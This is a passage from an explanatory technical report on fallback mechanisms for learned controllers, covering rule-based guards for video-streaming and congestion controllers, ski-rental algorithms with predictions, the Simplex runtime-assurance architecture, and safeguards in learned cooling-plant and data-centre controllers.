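2. It compares the two actions and labels the state "back off", "push harder" or "leave alone".
3. It converts each measurement into simple conditions, using percentiles from ordinary traffic. One such condition is that the video buffer is in the lowest 10% of its usual range.
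4. A rule-learning program finds combinations of conditions that predict the labels.

One rule requires Pensieve to choose a bitrate below 750 kilobits per second when the buffer and a recent connection speed are both in their lowest 10%, a recent download delay is in its highest 5%, and the next chunk is unusually large.

When a rule fires, the learned controller keeps most of its control. REGUARD raises or lowers Sage's action by a fixed amount. For Pensieve and Park, it rules out some options and picks the remaining one that the controller ranks highest. A false alarm therefore does less harm than it would if another controller took over completely.

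The first round of rules closed 85% of the gap for Pensieve, 80% for Sage and 79% for Park, on test scenarios that REGUARD had not used to derive the rules. The rules also slightly improved performance in ordinary conditions, whereas retraining the controllers sometimes made it much worse. Hè and colleagues then repeated the search against the protected controllers. The average gap in the scenarios the search found for Sage fell from 63.8% to 15.3% after one round of rules, and to 3.8% after two.

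### What REGUARD's gap measures

The reference for Sage and Park is the best heuristic for each scenario, chosen in hindsight. Suppose BBR scores 90 in one scenario and 40 in another, while Cubic scores 50 and 80. The reference averages 85, but either heuristic alone averages 65. An operator who installed a single heuristic as a backstop would recover less than REGUARD's gap suggests, unless that heuristic was best in almost every scenario. Hè and colleagues compared their rules with several kinds of retraining, but not with switching to a single fixed heuristic, so the results don't show how well an ordinary backstop would have done.

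The rules are also learned, even though they look like hand-written thresholds. They may not cover failures the search never found. On scenarios from other search methods, they closed from 22% of the gap (for Pensieve) to 98.5% (for Sage). Their percentiles come from one set of ordinary traffic, so an operator who moved the controller to a much faster network might have to recompute them. But the rules are short enough for an engineer to read and check, unlike the neural network they correct.

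Finally, Sage's loss of 63.8% is an average over conditions that the search chose to be bad for it. The search doesn't measure how often such conditions occur, and an operator would still have to estimate that to decide whether a trigger is worth its false alarms.

### Should the system hand over at all?

Lin and Lee (2025), in *Monitor and Recover*, argue against having a model abstain when it detects distribution shift. Their first objection is that a system can often cope with a shift, so many alarms are needless. In hospitals, over-cautious monitors have led to alarm fatigue, in which staff stop responding to alarms, endangering patients. Their second objection is that abstaining leaves nobody in control if no human is available to take over.

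They propose monitoring safety directly and helping the learned component recover. For monitoring, they cite their own system for simulated vehicles. It predicts the vehicle's path, calculates how close the path comes to breaking a safety requirement, and adds a margin based on recent prediction errors. It caught most violations even under distribution shift, but it still needs to run faster for real-time use. For recovery, they cite a program that corrects an image in a series of steps, such as removing noise, to make it more like the training data. This partly restored the accuracy of image classifiers.

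The box-closing results support the objection about needless alarms, because the novelty triggers went off in every successful run with an unfamiliar box. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), a review, states that distribution shifts will significantly degrade a model's accuracy. The results fit that claim too, since unfamiliar boxes cut the success rate from 91% to 41%, but unfamiliarity did not show which runs would fail. The review recommends monitoring inputs, outputs and the model's performance over time, which would help to tell the runs that will fail from those that will succeed.

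The objection about inaction is weaker when a working backstop exists. For example, when Pensieve hands control to the buffer rule, the video keeps playing. Inaction is a serious problem for a robot whose only alternative is to freeze, but that is mainly a reason to build a better fallback.

Recovery also keeps the learned component in control, which carries a risk that a handover to a simple rule avoids. *Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift* (2026) describes an ensemble that keeps training while it runs, using its own combined decision as the correct answer. Members with high uncertainty estimates count for less in that decision. This can help when a corrupted input confuses only some of the members and their uncertainty estimates reflect it. But if most of them make the same mistake with high confidence, as the image models of Li and colleagues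 often did, the training will reinforce the mistake.

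## What can be proved about combining a forecast with a threshold rule?

For some simple decisions, a forecast combined with a threshold rule provably costs little more than the best choice in hindsight when the forecast is right, and at most a fixed multiple of it when the forecast is wrong. The standard example is the ski-rental problem, in which a skier must decide whether to rent or buy without knowing how many days they will ski. The proof covers every possible forecast and outcome, so the system doesn't need to detect unfamiliar conditions. However, the combination does worse than fully trusting the forecast when the forecast is right, and its worst case is worse than that of the threshold rule alone. The field that studies such guarantees is called algorithms with predictions.

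### Renting or buying skis

A skier can rent skis for 1 a day or buy them for b, without knowing how many days the season will last. If it lasts x days, the best choice in hindsight costs the smaller of x and b.

The break-even rule is to rent until the total rent would reach the purchase price, and then buy. If skis cost 100 to buy and 1 a day to rent, the skier rents for 99 days and buys on day 100. In a season shorter than 100 days, the skier spends the least possible. In a season of 100 days or more, the skier spends 99 + 100 = 199, while buying on the first day would have cost 100.

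A rule's competitive ratio is its cost divided by the best cost in hindsight, taken at the season length where this ratio is largest. The break-even rule has a ratio of 2 − 1/b, which is 1.99 here, and no other fixed buying day has a lower one. If the skier buys on day M and the season ends that evening, the total cost is M − 1 + b. When M is less than b, renting throughout would have cost only M, so the ratio is 1 + (b − 1)/M, which grows as M gets smaller. When M is greater than b, the skier has paid at least 2b, while buying on the first day would have cost b, so the ratio is at least 2.

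Choosing the buying day at random can lower the expected ratio to about 1.58, as long as the length of the season doesn't depend on the random choice.

### Moving the buying day

Suppose a model predicts that the season will last y days. A skier who fully trusts the forecast buys on the first day if y is at least b, and otherwise never buys. This is the best choice whenever the forecast is right, but its competitive ratio has no limit. If the model predicts a short season but it lasts 1,000 days, the skier pays 1,000 instead of 100.

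Purohit, Svitkina and Kumar (2018), in *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions*, instead let the forecast move the buying day earlier or later. Their rule has a trust parameter λ between 0 and 1, and a smaller λ means more trust:

buying day = λ·b if y ≥ b, and b/λ if y < b, rounded up

The bounds follow from four cases, leaving aside rounding:

- The model correctly predicts a long season. The skier pays λb in rent and b for the skis, while the best cost is b. The ratio is 1 + λ.
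- The model wrongly predicts a long season. At worst, the season ends on the day of the purchase. The skier has paid (1 + λ)b, and renting would have cost λb, so the ratio is 1 + 1/λ.
- The model correctly predicts a short season. The season ends before the buying day, so the skier only rents, which is the best choice.
- The model wrongly predicts a short season. At worst, the season reaches day b/λ. The skier has paid b/λ + b, and the best cost is b, so the ratio is again 1 + 1/λ.

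The cost is therefore at most about 1 + λ times the best cost when the forecast is right (called consistency), and at most 1 + 1/λ times the best cost however wrong the forecast is (called robustness).

With b = 100 and λ = 0.5, the skier buys on day 50 if the model predicts a long season and on day 200 if it predicts a short one. The table compares the total costs:

| Forecast | Actual season | Best in hindsight | Break-even rule | Full trust | λ = 0.5 |
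|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 300 days | 100 | 199 | 100 | 149 |
| Long | 50 days | 50 | 50 | 100 | 149 |
| Long | 1 day | 1 | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| Short | 60 days | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Short | 300 days | 100 | 199 | 300 | 299 |
| Short | 1,000 days | 100 | 199 | 1,000 | 299 |

The purchase on day 200 works as a backstop, since it happens only after the forecast of a short season has clearly failed. It saves almost nothing in a 300-day season and becomes valuable only when the forecast error is much larger. In the 50-day season, the combined rule costs more than fully trusting the forecast, because the skier rents for 49 days and then buys skis for a single day.

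Of the four rows with a wrong forecast, the break-even rule costs less than the combination in three and the same in the fourth. If the climate changed so that every season was long, but a model kept predicting short ones, the combination would cost 299 each year and the break-even rule 199. The combination can gain from good forecasts at a limited risk, but it doesn't make the threshold rule safer.

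Purohit and colleagues also prove a bound that depends on the size of the error:

cost / best cost ≤ 1 + λ + |y − x| / ((1 − λ) × best cost)

If the model predicts 110 days and the season lasts 90, the ratio is guaranteed to be at most 1.94, and it is actually 149/90, or 1.66. A small error therefore does limited damage, even when it puts the forecast on the wrong side of 100 days.

### The price of protection

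*Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms* (Wei and Zhang, 2020) showed that for large b, no deterministic rule can improve on either the bound for good forecasts or the worst-case bound without worsening the other. Suppose the model predicts a very long season. To pay at most (1 + λ)b if the forecast is right, the skier has to buy by about day λb. But if the season then ends on the day of the purchase, the skier has paid at least 1 + 1/λ times the lowest possible cost.

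Trusting the forecast more by reducing λ from 0.5 to 0.1 lowers the first bound from 1.5 to 1.1 but raises the second from 3 to 11.

This limit applies to the worst forecast the model could give, so it is possible to do better for particular forecasts. Li, Christianson and Li (2025), in *Prediction-Specific Design of Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, point out that after a forecast of a short season, the skier can buy on day b. If the forecast is right, the season ends before then and the cost is still the best possible. If it is wrong, the skier pays at most 199 instead of 299.

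This change makes the rule more sensitive to small errors. If the model predicts 99 days and the season lasts 100, the new rule buys on the last day and costs 199, while the older rule keeps renting and costs 100. Waiting until day 200 is cheaper for every season from 100 to 198 days. The two standard bounds don't reflect this difference, because one applies only when the forecast is exactly correct and the other covers errors of any size. Li, Christianson and Li note that rules with the best possible pair of bounds can be brittle in this way, and they design an error-tolerant method for a related problem, choosing when to sell to get the highest price.

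### Average performance

A bound on the worst case doesn't determine how well a rule does on average. Purohit and colleagues simulated seasons of 1 to 400 days, all equally likely, with skis costing 100. They made each forecast by adding random noise to the season's true length. With λ = 0.5, their rule did better on average than the best randomized rule that uses no forecast, even when the noise had a standard deviation of 200 days.

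However, the choice of seasons contributed to this result. Three quarters of the simulated seasons lasted at least 100 days, which favors buying early. A skier who ignored the forecast and always bought on day 50 would have averaged a ratio of about 1.50, compared with about 1.75 for the break-even rule and 1.58 for the random rule. Perfect forecasts would have lowered the average only to 1.37.

Li, Christianson and Li tested a randomized version of their rule on recorded storage requests from a smartphone. Keeping a device awake between requests is like renting because it uses power continuously, and putting it to sleep is like buying because waking it has a one-time cost. Their rule had the lowest cost ratio except when forecasts were very good, when trusting the forecast fully gave a lower one.

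These forecasts were also the true values plus random noise, so the errors went in both directions. A model given inputs unlike its training data may err in the same direction every time, and only the worst-case bound covers that case.

### Forecasts with stated uncertainty

Using a single λ means trusting every forecast equally, although many models also estimate how likely they are to be right. In *Algorithms with Calibrated Machine Learning Predictions*, Shen, Vitercik and Wikum (2025) use a model that gives a probability v that the season will last longer than b days. They assume the model is calibrated, meaning that among the cases where it gives a probability of 90%, the season lasts longer than b days 90% of the time.

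If the skier rents for k days before buying, with k less than b, a long season costs 1 + k/b times the best cost and a short one at most 1 + b/k times. The expected ratio is therefore at most

1 + v·k/b + (1 − v)·b/k

The bound on the expected ratio is smallest when k = b·√((1 − v)/v). With b = 100 and v = 90%, the skier rents for about 33 days and then buys, and the expected ratio is at most 1.6. When v is 80% or less, renting for the full b days gives a better bound, 1 + v. With the better of these two choices, the expected ratio is at most 1.8 for every v.

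Shen and colleagues tested the method on records from New York's Citi Bike scheme, as if each rider had to choose between paying by the minute and buying a day pass. It often had the lowest average cost of the methods they compared, though this depended on how ride lengths were distributed.

The bound of 1.8 is an average over cases like those used to calibrate the model, so it can fail under distribution shift. If the model gives a 99% chance of a long season, but conditions have changed and the season lasts 11 days, the skier rents for 10 days, buys, and pays about 110 instead of 11. Shen and colleagues let the user enter an allowance for calibration error, which delays the purchase. An allowance of 10 percentage points limits the worst-case cost to about 4.3 times the lowest possible cost, and an allowance of a third or more makes the method the same as the break-even rule.

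A model can also forecast a probability for every possible season length. *Robust and Consistent Ski Rental with Distributional Advice* (Kim and Fan, 2026) gives an example in which renting skis costs 1 a day, buying them costs 3, and the season has an 80% chance of lasting one day and a 20% chance of lasting five. The best plan is to rent on the first day and buy on the second if the season continues. This costs 1.6 on average, compared with 1.8 for always renting and 3 for buying at once. A skier who fully trusted a single predicted length would never choose this plan.

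To limit the damage from a wrong forecast, Kim and Fan calculate the best buying day and move it into the range from λb to b/λ if it falls outside. The worst-case ratio is then about 1 + 1/λ, as before. In simulations with correct forecasts, their methods performed roughly 5 to 20% better than adapted versions of the older rules.

One of Kim and Fan's worked examples contains a mistake that matters for anyone using their method. With λ = 1/3 and skis costing 90, the season is equally likely to last 60 or 180 days. They say the best plan is to buy after 60 days, at an average cost of 105, but buying on the first day costs only 90. Their method would move that first-day purchase to day 30, at a cost of 119, which is no better than the older rule. To get the cost of 105, the skier has to search for the cheapest day within the permitted range, rather than find the cheapest day overall and then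 move it into that range.

In *Ski Rental with Distributional Predictions of Unknown Quality*, Cui and Dinitz (2026) instead have the skier wait √b days past the best buying day for the forecast, where b is the price of skis. If skis cost 100, the skier waits 10 more days. Suppose the model predicts that many seasons will end on day 30, which makes day 31 look like a good time to buy. If those seasons actually end on day 31, the skier will often buy skis and use them for only one day. Waiting 10 more days avoids this and adds at most 10 in rent. A second rule moves the purchase earlier when the forecast gives little chance of a season lasting that long.

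Cui and Dinitz prove that the extra cost over the best plan for the true probabilities is at most proportional to √b when the forecast is correct and to b·log b when it is arbitrarily wrong. They also prove that no method with the first guarantee can substantially improve on the second.

### Machines and caches

The ski-rental bounds extend to computing capacity. Purohit and colleagues consider a company that can rent a machine from a cloud provider for 1 a day or buy one for b, while the number it needs changes daily. They treat each machine as a separate ski-rental problem. The tenth machine, for example, is needed only on days when demand is at least ten, and those days make up its "season". The bounds of 1 + λ and 1 + 1/λ still hold for the total cost. An autoscaler that runs the larger of its forecast and reactive capacities has no such limit on cost, because a forecast can be too high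 by any amount.

In caching, a forecast can sometimes be combined with a backstop without losing any performance when the forecast is right. When a cache is full, it has to remove a page to make room for another. The best choice is the page whose next request is furthest in the future. A system that fully trusts predictions of those requests is optimal when they are right, but can do arbitrarily badly when they are wrong.

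*Robustifying Learning-Augmented Caching Efficiently without Compromising 1-Consistency* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) adds a backstop called GUARD. GUARD divides time into phases, each of which lasts until every page that was in the cache at the start has been requested or removed. If a page is removed and then requested again within the same phase, GUARD treats this as evidence of a wrong prediction and protects the page until the phase ends. To make room for it, GUARD removes a random page from those left over from the start of the phase.

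Chen and colleagues prove that this never happens under perfect predictions, so GUARD then adds no cache misses. Under arbitrary predictions, the expected number of misses is at most 2H + 2 times the minimum, where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k. For a cache of 100 pages, that is about 12.4 times the minimum. The limit for a standard random method without predictions is about 9.4 times, so the combination again has a somewhat weaker worst-case guarantee than the simple rule alone. *Towards Optimal Robustness in Learning-Augmented Paging* (2026) further improves the worst-case guarantees for this problem.

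Caching probably allows the better result because each mistake is small and soon becomes visible. GUARD can follow the predictions until one fails, while the skier must make one large purchase before knowing whether the forecast was right. Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) caution in their survey, *Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, that GUARD's proof relies on the structure of caching and doesn't carry over to other problems.

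### What the proofs assume

The ski-rental theorem assumes that renting and buying both work immediately. The skier always has skis, so buying late costs only money. An online service that is short of capacity may have no temporary capacity to rent while a new server starts. Its users then see errors during this actuation delay, and the theorem puts no limit on that harm.

The guarantee also assumes that the skier knows the price of skis. Suppose the skier expects to pay 100, but the shop charges 200 when the skier buys on day 100. If the season ends that day, the skier has paid 299, while renting throughout would have cost 100. The ratio is 2.99 instead of the guaranteed 1.99. Operators often have to guess the equivalent price, such as the cost of an outage.

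Finally, a proof that allows any error in the forecast can still depend on perfect measurement. Here, the skier has to count the days correctly. If the counter misses every other day, a skier following the break-even rule buys on day 200 and pays 299 instead of at most 199.

Zhao and colleagues list further gaps between the theory and working systems. Most proofs leave out the overhead of making and updating predictions and switching methods. They also usually require the operator to choose λ before knowing the forecast's accuracy. Lowering trust after several bad forecasts requires timely evidence and a separate proof. A guarantee for one component also doesn't automatically extend to a system whose components share resources and affect one another's predictions.

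## What must hold for a fixed fallback to keep a physical system safe?

A fixed fallback can keep a physical system safe if it takes over while it can still bring the system back from danger. This requires a correct reading of the system's state, a fallback that works from every state in which it may have to take over, and a known upper limit on the delay in switching to it. None of this depends on the learned controller, so inputs unfamiliar to that controller can't break the guarantee. A change in the machinery can break it, because engineers use a model of the machinery to calculate the latest time the fallback can take over. Two trials on the cooling plants of large buildings had no proof that the fallback would keep the system safe. They relied on fixed rules that engineers trusted from experience, and the learned controller used about 9% and 13% less energy than those rules.

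### The Simplex architecture

Runtime assurance means checking a controller's commands while the system runs and overriding the dangerous ones. The automatic rescue of the unconscious F-16 pilot was an example. A common design for it, the Simplex architecture, has three parts:

- The high-performance controller normally runs the system. Nobody has verified it, and it can be a neural network.
- The safe controller is simple enough for engineers to prove what it will do.
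- The monitor checks the state of the system and decides which controller is in charge.

According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025), engineers first used the design to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems. For example, a learned controller might fill and drain a chemical tank to maximize production. The monitor compares the tank's level with a limit, and the safe controller closes the inlet valve if the level reaches it. In this simple case, the monitor and the safe controller together form a threshold trip.

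The safe controller is much easier to verify because it doesn't have to run the plant well. As Hobbs and colleagues point out, the verification gets no harder when the main controller becomes more complex. Engineers also don't have to repeat the verification when the main controller changes, so an operator could retrain the neural network every night.

### Where the fallback can still recover

The safe region contains every state that currently breaks no limit. The tank overflows at 100%, so its safe region is every level below that. The recoverable region contains the states from which the fallback can keep the system inside the safe region from then on. It is smaller than the safe region because machinery takes time to respond.

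Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit anything yet, but it can't stop in time. If its brakes slow it at a rate a, it can stop within a distance d only if

speed ≤ √(2·a·d)

A car that brakes at 8 meters per second squared can stop before hitting a wall two feet away only if it is going 7 miles per hour or less. At 100 miles per hour, it has to start braking about 125 meters away.

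Now suppose the level in the tank rises by 2 percentage points a minute, and the system needs 3 minutes to detect a high level and close the valve. The level rises by 6 points in that time, so the trip must be set at 94% or lower. A trip at 97% would act while the tank was still safe, but the tank would overflow anyway. In general,

highest trip setting = limit − fastest rise × longest delay − largest sensor error

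An autoscaler's reserve is also a growth rate multiplied by a delay, but a safety guarantee must be based on the fastest growth and longest delay that can occur. The table shows how a fallback that trips at 94% fails when one of the assumptions is wrong.

| Condition | Highest trip setting | Peak level with a trip at 94% |
|---|---|---|
| As designed | 94% | 100% |
| Level rises by 4 points a minute | 88% | 106% |
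| Detection and closing take 5 minutes | 90% | 104% |
| Sensor reads 3 points too low | 91% | 103% |

A cautious trip can also interrupt production unnecessarily. If the level is rising by only 1 point a minute, the tank is recoverable up to 97%, but the trip still occurs at 94%. A monitor that measured the rate as well as the level could trip later, but it would depend on two measurements instead of one.

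The F-16's collision-avoidance system takes this second approach. It keeps simulating its one recovery maneuver and acts when the simulated path comes too close to the terrain. To set this threshold, researchers in 1995 had pilots fly toward the ground and start the recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded that pilots would not consider an activation a nuisance if it came less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. Nuisance activations mattered because pilots can turn the system off, and one said a single false activation would probably make them do so.

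The recoverable region also depends on the fallback. If a faster valve and sensor cut the tank's total delay to one minute, the trip point could rise to 98%, giving the learned controller a wider operating range. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, get a similar benefit by switching a mobile robot among several safe controllers. They report that the robot stayed safe when they injected faults.

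### What the guarantee depends on

The proof works one step at a time. Before each step, the monitor predicts the state that the learned controller's command would lead to, and lets the command through only if that state is in the recoverable region. Otherwise the fallback takes over, and it can still recover the system because the current state is in the region. A system that starts in the recoverable region therefore never leaves it, whatever the learned controller does.

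The monitor has to check more than the current state. If it measures the tank's level once a minute, it might record 93.9% and then 95.9%, which is already too late. It therefore has to predict the next reading, or the three-minute delay has to include the time between readings.

The monitor also needs an accurate reading of the state. If the tank's sensor sticks at 80%, the trip never acts. A false reading can also make the fallback dangerous. For example, a failed navigation unit could lead an aircraft to roll upside down and pull into the ground. The F-16 system guards against this by checking that its components are sending signals and that their readings are plausible. It doesn't act if a subsystem it needs has failed, which prevents a harmful maneuver but leaves the pilot without its protection.

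A true reading is harder to get from a learned component, such as a neural network that finds pedestrians in a self-driving car's camera images. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends a Simplex layer for machines that use large language and vision models, but warns that sensor noise and distribution shift will inevitably affect the picture of the world that such models provide. If the controller and the monitor both rely on that picture, one mistake in it can cause both to err. Running several copies of one component doesn't solve this, because they can all have the same design fault. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes using different algorithms or different kinds of sensors instead.

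The guarantee that the fallback will work from every switching point depends on the model used to calculate the recoverable region. Hobbs and colleagues note that the guarantee no longer holds if the real system differs significantly from that model, so distribution shift can still cause an accident. If a new pump doubles the rate at which the tank fills, the trip at 94% will act as designed, but too late to prevent an overflow. Engineers can allow for a range of filling rates, but this makes the recoverable region smaller.

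The fallback must also not cause harm itself. The F-16's pull-up could be dangerous during aerial refueling, landing or very slow flight, so the designers blocked it then. They ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions.

Finally, the delay needs an upper limit, and the trip must be set for that limit rather than for the average delay. If a valve usually closes in one minute but sometimes takes five, the trip must leave five minutes for it to close, and no trip setting will work if the valve has rusted open.

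### Returning control and softening the switch

A monitor that returns control to the learned controller as soon as the system is back in the recoverable region can cause rapid switching. The learned controller pushes the system toward the boundary, the fallback pulls it back, and the cycle repeats. This can wear out the equipment, and it can make the system unstable even if each controller would keep it stable on its own.

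*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot whose fallback must stay in charge for a minimum time. The learned controller gets control back only when that time has passed and its next command would keep the robot in the recoverable region. The robot delivers parcels on sidewalks two meters wide, so it has to stay within one meter of its path. According to the paper, stability doesn't guarantee this, because a robot can swing from side to side, hit something, and still settle on the path eventually.

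A safety filter avoids abrupt switches by changing the learned controller's command as little as possible. It chooses the permitted command closest to the one the controller proposed. Suppose the tank's inflow can change only once every three minutes. The filter then allows an inflow of up to

(100 − level) / 3

points a minute. At 91% full, the limit is 3 points a minute. If the learned controller asks for 5, the filter sends 3, while a Simplex switch would close the valve. The filter needs more computing power than a switch, and it relies just as much on a correct model of the tank.

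### A neural network with a two-millisecond monitor

Nesti and colleagues built a Simplex system for a Furuta pendulum, a rod hinged to the end of a rotating arm. The controller has to move the arm to keep the rod upright. They trained the learned controller, a small neural network with 769 parameters, in a simulator. The fallback multiplied the errors in the two angles and their speeds by fixed numbers to set the motor's voltage.

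The monitor combined the same four measurements into an instability index, which was 0 when the rod was perfectly balanced and 1 at the edge of the estimated recoverable region. A simplified version with made-up numbers is

index = (angle / 10)² + (angular speed / 50)²

A rod that leans by 8 degrees and moves at 20 degrees per second has an index of 0.8, so the network stays in control. At 40 degrees per second, the index is 1.28 and the fallback takes over. The real index also accounts for how the measurements interact. After a handover, the network regained control only once the index fell below 0.1, which prevented rapid switching.

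After a strong push, the network drove the pendulum toward instability. The monitor switched to the fallback, which brought the pendulum back near balance, and the network then resumed control.

The system also had to handle variable delays, because software for running neural networks is usually built for good average speed and can produce some outputs late. The researchers therefore ran the network and the safety functions in two isolated parts of one computer. The monitor ran every 2 milliseconds, and the motor received a new command every 4. Over 10,000 measurements, the network's output took between 0.29 and 3.98 milliseconds to arrive, so the slowest barely met the deadline. The monitor also checked for missing outputs and could switch to the fallback if one didn't arrive, so a slow network made the system rely on the fallback more often but didn't delay it.

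The safety guarantee was incomplete, however. The monitor checked the current state rather than the predicted one because the computer had little time to spare. Nesti and colleagues thought this was acceptable because their estimate of the recoverable region was cautious, and the omission caused no failures in their experiments. They also ran simulations from points on the edge of the region, varying the pendulum's parameters by 5%, and the fallback never failed. As they acknowledge, testing a sample of points can't prove that the fallback works from all of them.

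They also fitted the design to a small rover that drives along a corridor. Equations that cover every obstacle a rover might meet are difficult to write, so its monitor used zones based on the distance to nearby objects. These zones are similar to the tank's trip because they protect the rover only if they are longer than its stopping distance.

### A fallback that nobody has verified

For complicated machines, it can be very hard to design a fallback that provably works from every state. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, check each recovery plan while the machine is running instead. At every step:

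1. The main controller proposes a command.
2. The fallback controller adds further commands to make a complete plan that should end in a safe state.
3. A decision module simulates the plan. If the machine would stay safe indefinitely, the module stores the plan and carries out its first command.
4. If the plan is unsafe, or the check takes too long, the module continues with the last plan it stored.

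The system must start with a safe plan. After that, the module replaces it only with another safe plan, so neither controller has to be reliable. If both stop working, the machine still has a safe plan to follow.

The researchers tested this on simulated F-16s that started around a circle and flew toward its center at the same altitude. The circle was 70,000 feet wide in the test with four aircraft and 90,000 feet wide in the tests with three and 15. The main controller sent each aircraft straight across. The fallback was a set of neural networks that give turning instructions to avoid collisions, compressed from a table of hundreds of gigabytes. The original system was designed for two aircraft, but the researchers used it with more. The starting plan had each aircraft fly in its own circle forever.

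When the neural networks alone controlled three aircraft, two came within 175 feet of each other, below the 500-foot threshold for a near miss. With the decision module and a required separation of 1,500 feet, the aircraft stayed at least 1,602 feet apart. With 15 aircraft, there was a collision under the networks alone, while the decision module kept all of them at least 1,500.5 feet apart.

The decision module also interfered less in one case where the networks were already safe. The networks kept four aircraft 5,342 feet apart, while the module let them come as close as 1,600 feet on much straighter routes.

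A margin of half a foot above the minimum separation is adequate only if the simulation is exact. The proof assumes an accurate model of the aircraft, and the tests didn't examine the effects of an inaccurate one. Each plan also covered every aircraft at once, so a pilot who ignored the plan could invalidate it. In a separate test with seven simulated robots, the researchers calculated all the positions the robots could reach given limited errors in measurement or movement. The calculation took about 2 milliseconds, but the robots' equations were far simpler than those of an F-16.

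Computing speed could be a problem for large groups of aircraft. The researchers' laptop simulated one F-16 about 55 times faster than real time. If it handled 15 aircraft one after another, it could simulate only about 7 seconds of flight for each in the 2 seconds between decisions, which is probably too short for a complete plan. The system would stay safe by following its stored plan, but the main controller would rarely be in charge. Faster code or several processors would help.

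### Two cooling plants

Industrial plants are often too complicated for anyone to calculate a recoverable region. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, tested a learned controller called BCOOLER on two chiller plants, which cool the water that air-conditioning systems circulate through large buildings. One plant served several university buildings, and the other served a complex with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic.

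Both plants already had a set of fixed rules, called the Sequence of Operations, for switching equipment on and off and choosing setpoints. A setpoint is a target for the equipment's own controllers, such as the temperature of the water leaving a chiller. BCOOLER took over choosing the setpoints but did not replace those controllers.

Every five minutes, BCOOLER generated up to 100,000 possible combinations of settings that obeyed 59 limits on the commands themselves. Ten neural networks then predicted the energy use of each combination and its effect on 24 measurements that also had limits, such as water temperatures. BCOOLER discarded a combination if

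average prediction + disagreement among the networks > limit

where disagreement is the standard deviation of the ten predictions. Suppose the water must not be warmer than 45 °F. An average prediction of 44.6 °F passes if the standard deviation is 0.2 °F, but not if it is 0.6 °F. BCOOLER usually chose the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a similar penalty for disagreement. About 5% of the time, it tried something promising but uncertain in order to learn more.

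BCOOLER could guarantee the 59 limits on commands because it could check a command before sending it, but the 24 limits on measurements held only if its forecasts were right. Some decisions also had effects beyond the 15 minutes the networks predicted. For example, a chiller could not switch on or off more than once every two hours, so hand-written rules set how many chillers to run.

In each three-month trial, BCOOLER and the fixed rules alternated daily, so they faced similar weather and demand. Luo and colleagues left out the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. BCOOLER used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. The savings were smaller in hot weather and under heavy loads, possibly because equipment already running near full capacity leaves the controller fewer choices.

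The comparison was fairly demanding because engineers had already tuned the fixed rules. However, the paper gives no margin of error for the savings. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also notes that the evidence comes from two field experiments, not a broad, lasting rollout.

### When the chiller plants went back to fixed rules

The fixed rules ran the plant by default, and BCOOLER could take over only after an operator had flipped a switch. Control went back to the rules when:

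- BCOOLER broke a limit by more than a tolerated amount.
- BCOOLER found no permitted settings, either because of a bug or because the limits contradicted each other.
- The researchers or Trane, the company that provided the building-management system, were uncomfortable with BCOOLER's choices.

After a manual handover, Trane had to flip the switch again before BCOOLER could resume. The paper does not report how often any of these handovers happened.

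Unlike Simplex, this arrangement had a first trigger that acted after a limit had been broken, and nobody had proved that the fixed rules could recover from every such state. It could still work because the facility managers tolerated small violations, and water that is slightly too warm for a few minutes rarely does much damage. A tank of toxic chemicals would need a trigger that acted earlier.

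BCOOLER stayed within the 24 measured limits most of the time, about as often as the fixed rules did. Both sometimes broke limits that turned out to be too strict, which the researchers and Trane then relaxed. The limits were hard to write down because the facility managers could recognize a bad situation but had never needed to list all such situations in advance.

Filtering a controller's commands may also prevent violations better than training alone. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) reports that one system, which combined training on examples with correction of the controller's actions, had far fewer temperature violations than a system trained with penalties for violations.

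The chiller trials also show how a sensor can undermine a filter. In one case, a chiller's own thermometer read 2 °F higher than the one on the main supply pipe, so BCOOLER learned to set the chiller to 47 °F to get 45 °F water in the pipe. If a technician had then recalibrated the chiller's thermometer, the same setting would have produced water at 47 °F, 2 °F over the limit. BCOOLER retrained daily and might have corrected this soon, but a fixed rule with a 45 °F setpoint would have kept the water within the limit throughout.

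### Safeguards for cooling data centers

BCOOLER grew out of an earlier system for Google's data centers, which Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe. That system also chose new settings every five minutes, using neural networks that ran in the cloud. It had eight safeguards:

- The system estimated its uncertainty and discarded actions in which it had low confidence.
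- Two separate checks compared each action with safety limits, one in the cloud and one in the data center's own control system.
- The cloud and the data center stayed in constant communication.
- A monitor continuously looked for broken limits.
- If the learned controller broke a limit, the system automatically switched to a neutral state.
- The switch was gradual, to avoid sudden changes in the equipment.
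- Fixed rules were available whenever the learned controller was not in charge.
- Human operators could override the learned controller at any time.

The local check is probably the most valuable of these if the cloud system fails, because it doesn't depend on the neural networks or the cloud's copy of the limits. But it may still use the same sensors, so a false temperature reading could make both checks wrong. Switching to the fallback after a limit is broken is safe only if the limit leaves enough time to recover. For example, if servers overheat at 35 °C and the room can warm by 3 °C before the fallback takes effect, the limit has to be 32 °C or lower.

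Gamble and Gao report average energy savings of about 30% after nine months, up from 12% at launch. These savings are relative to the data centers' past performance, which is weaker evidence than the daily alternation in the chiller trials. Google had restricted the learned controller to a narrow range of settings, accepting smaller savings for safety.

### Plants since 2025

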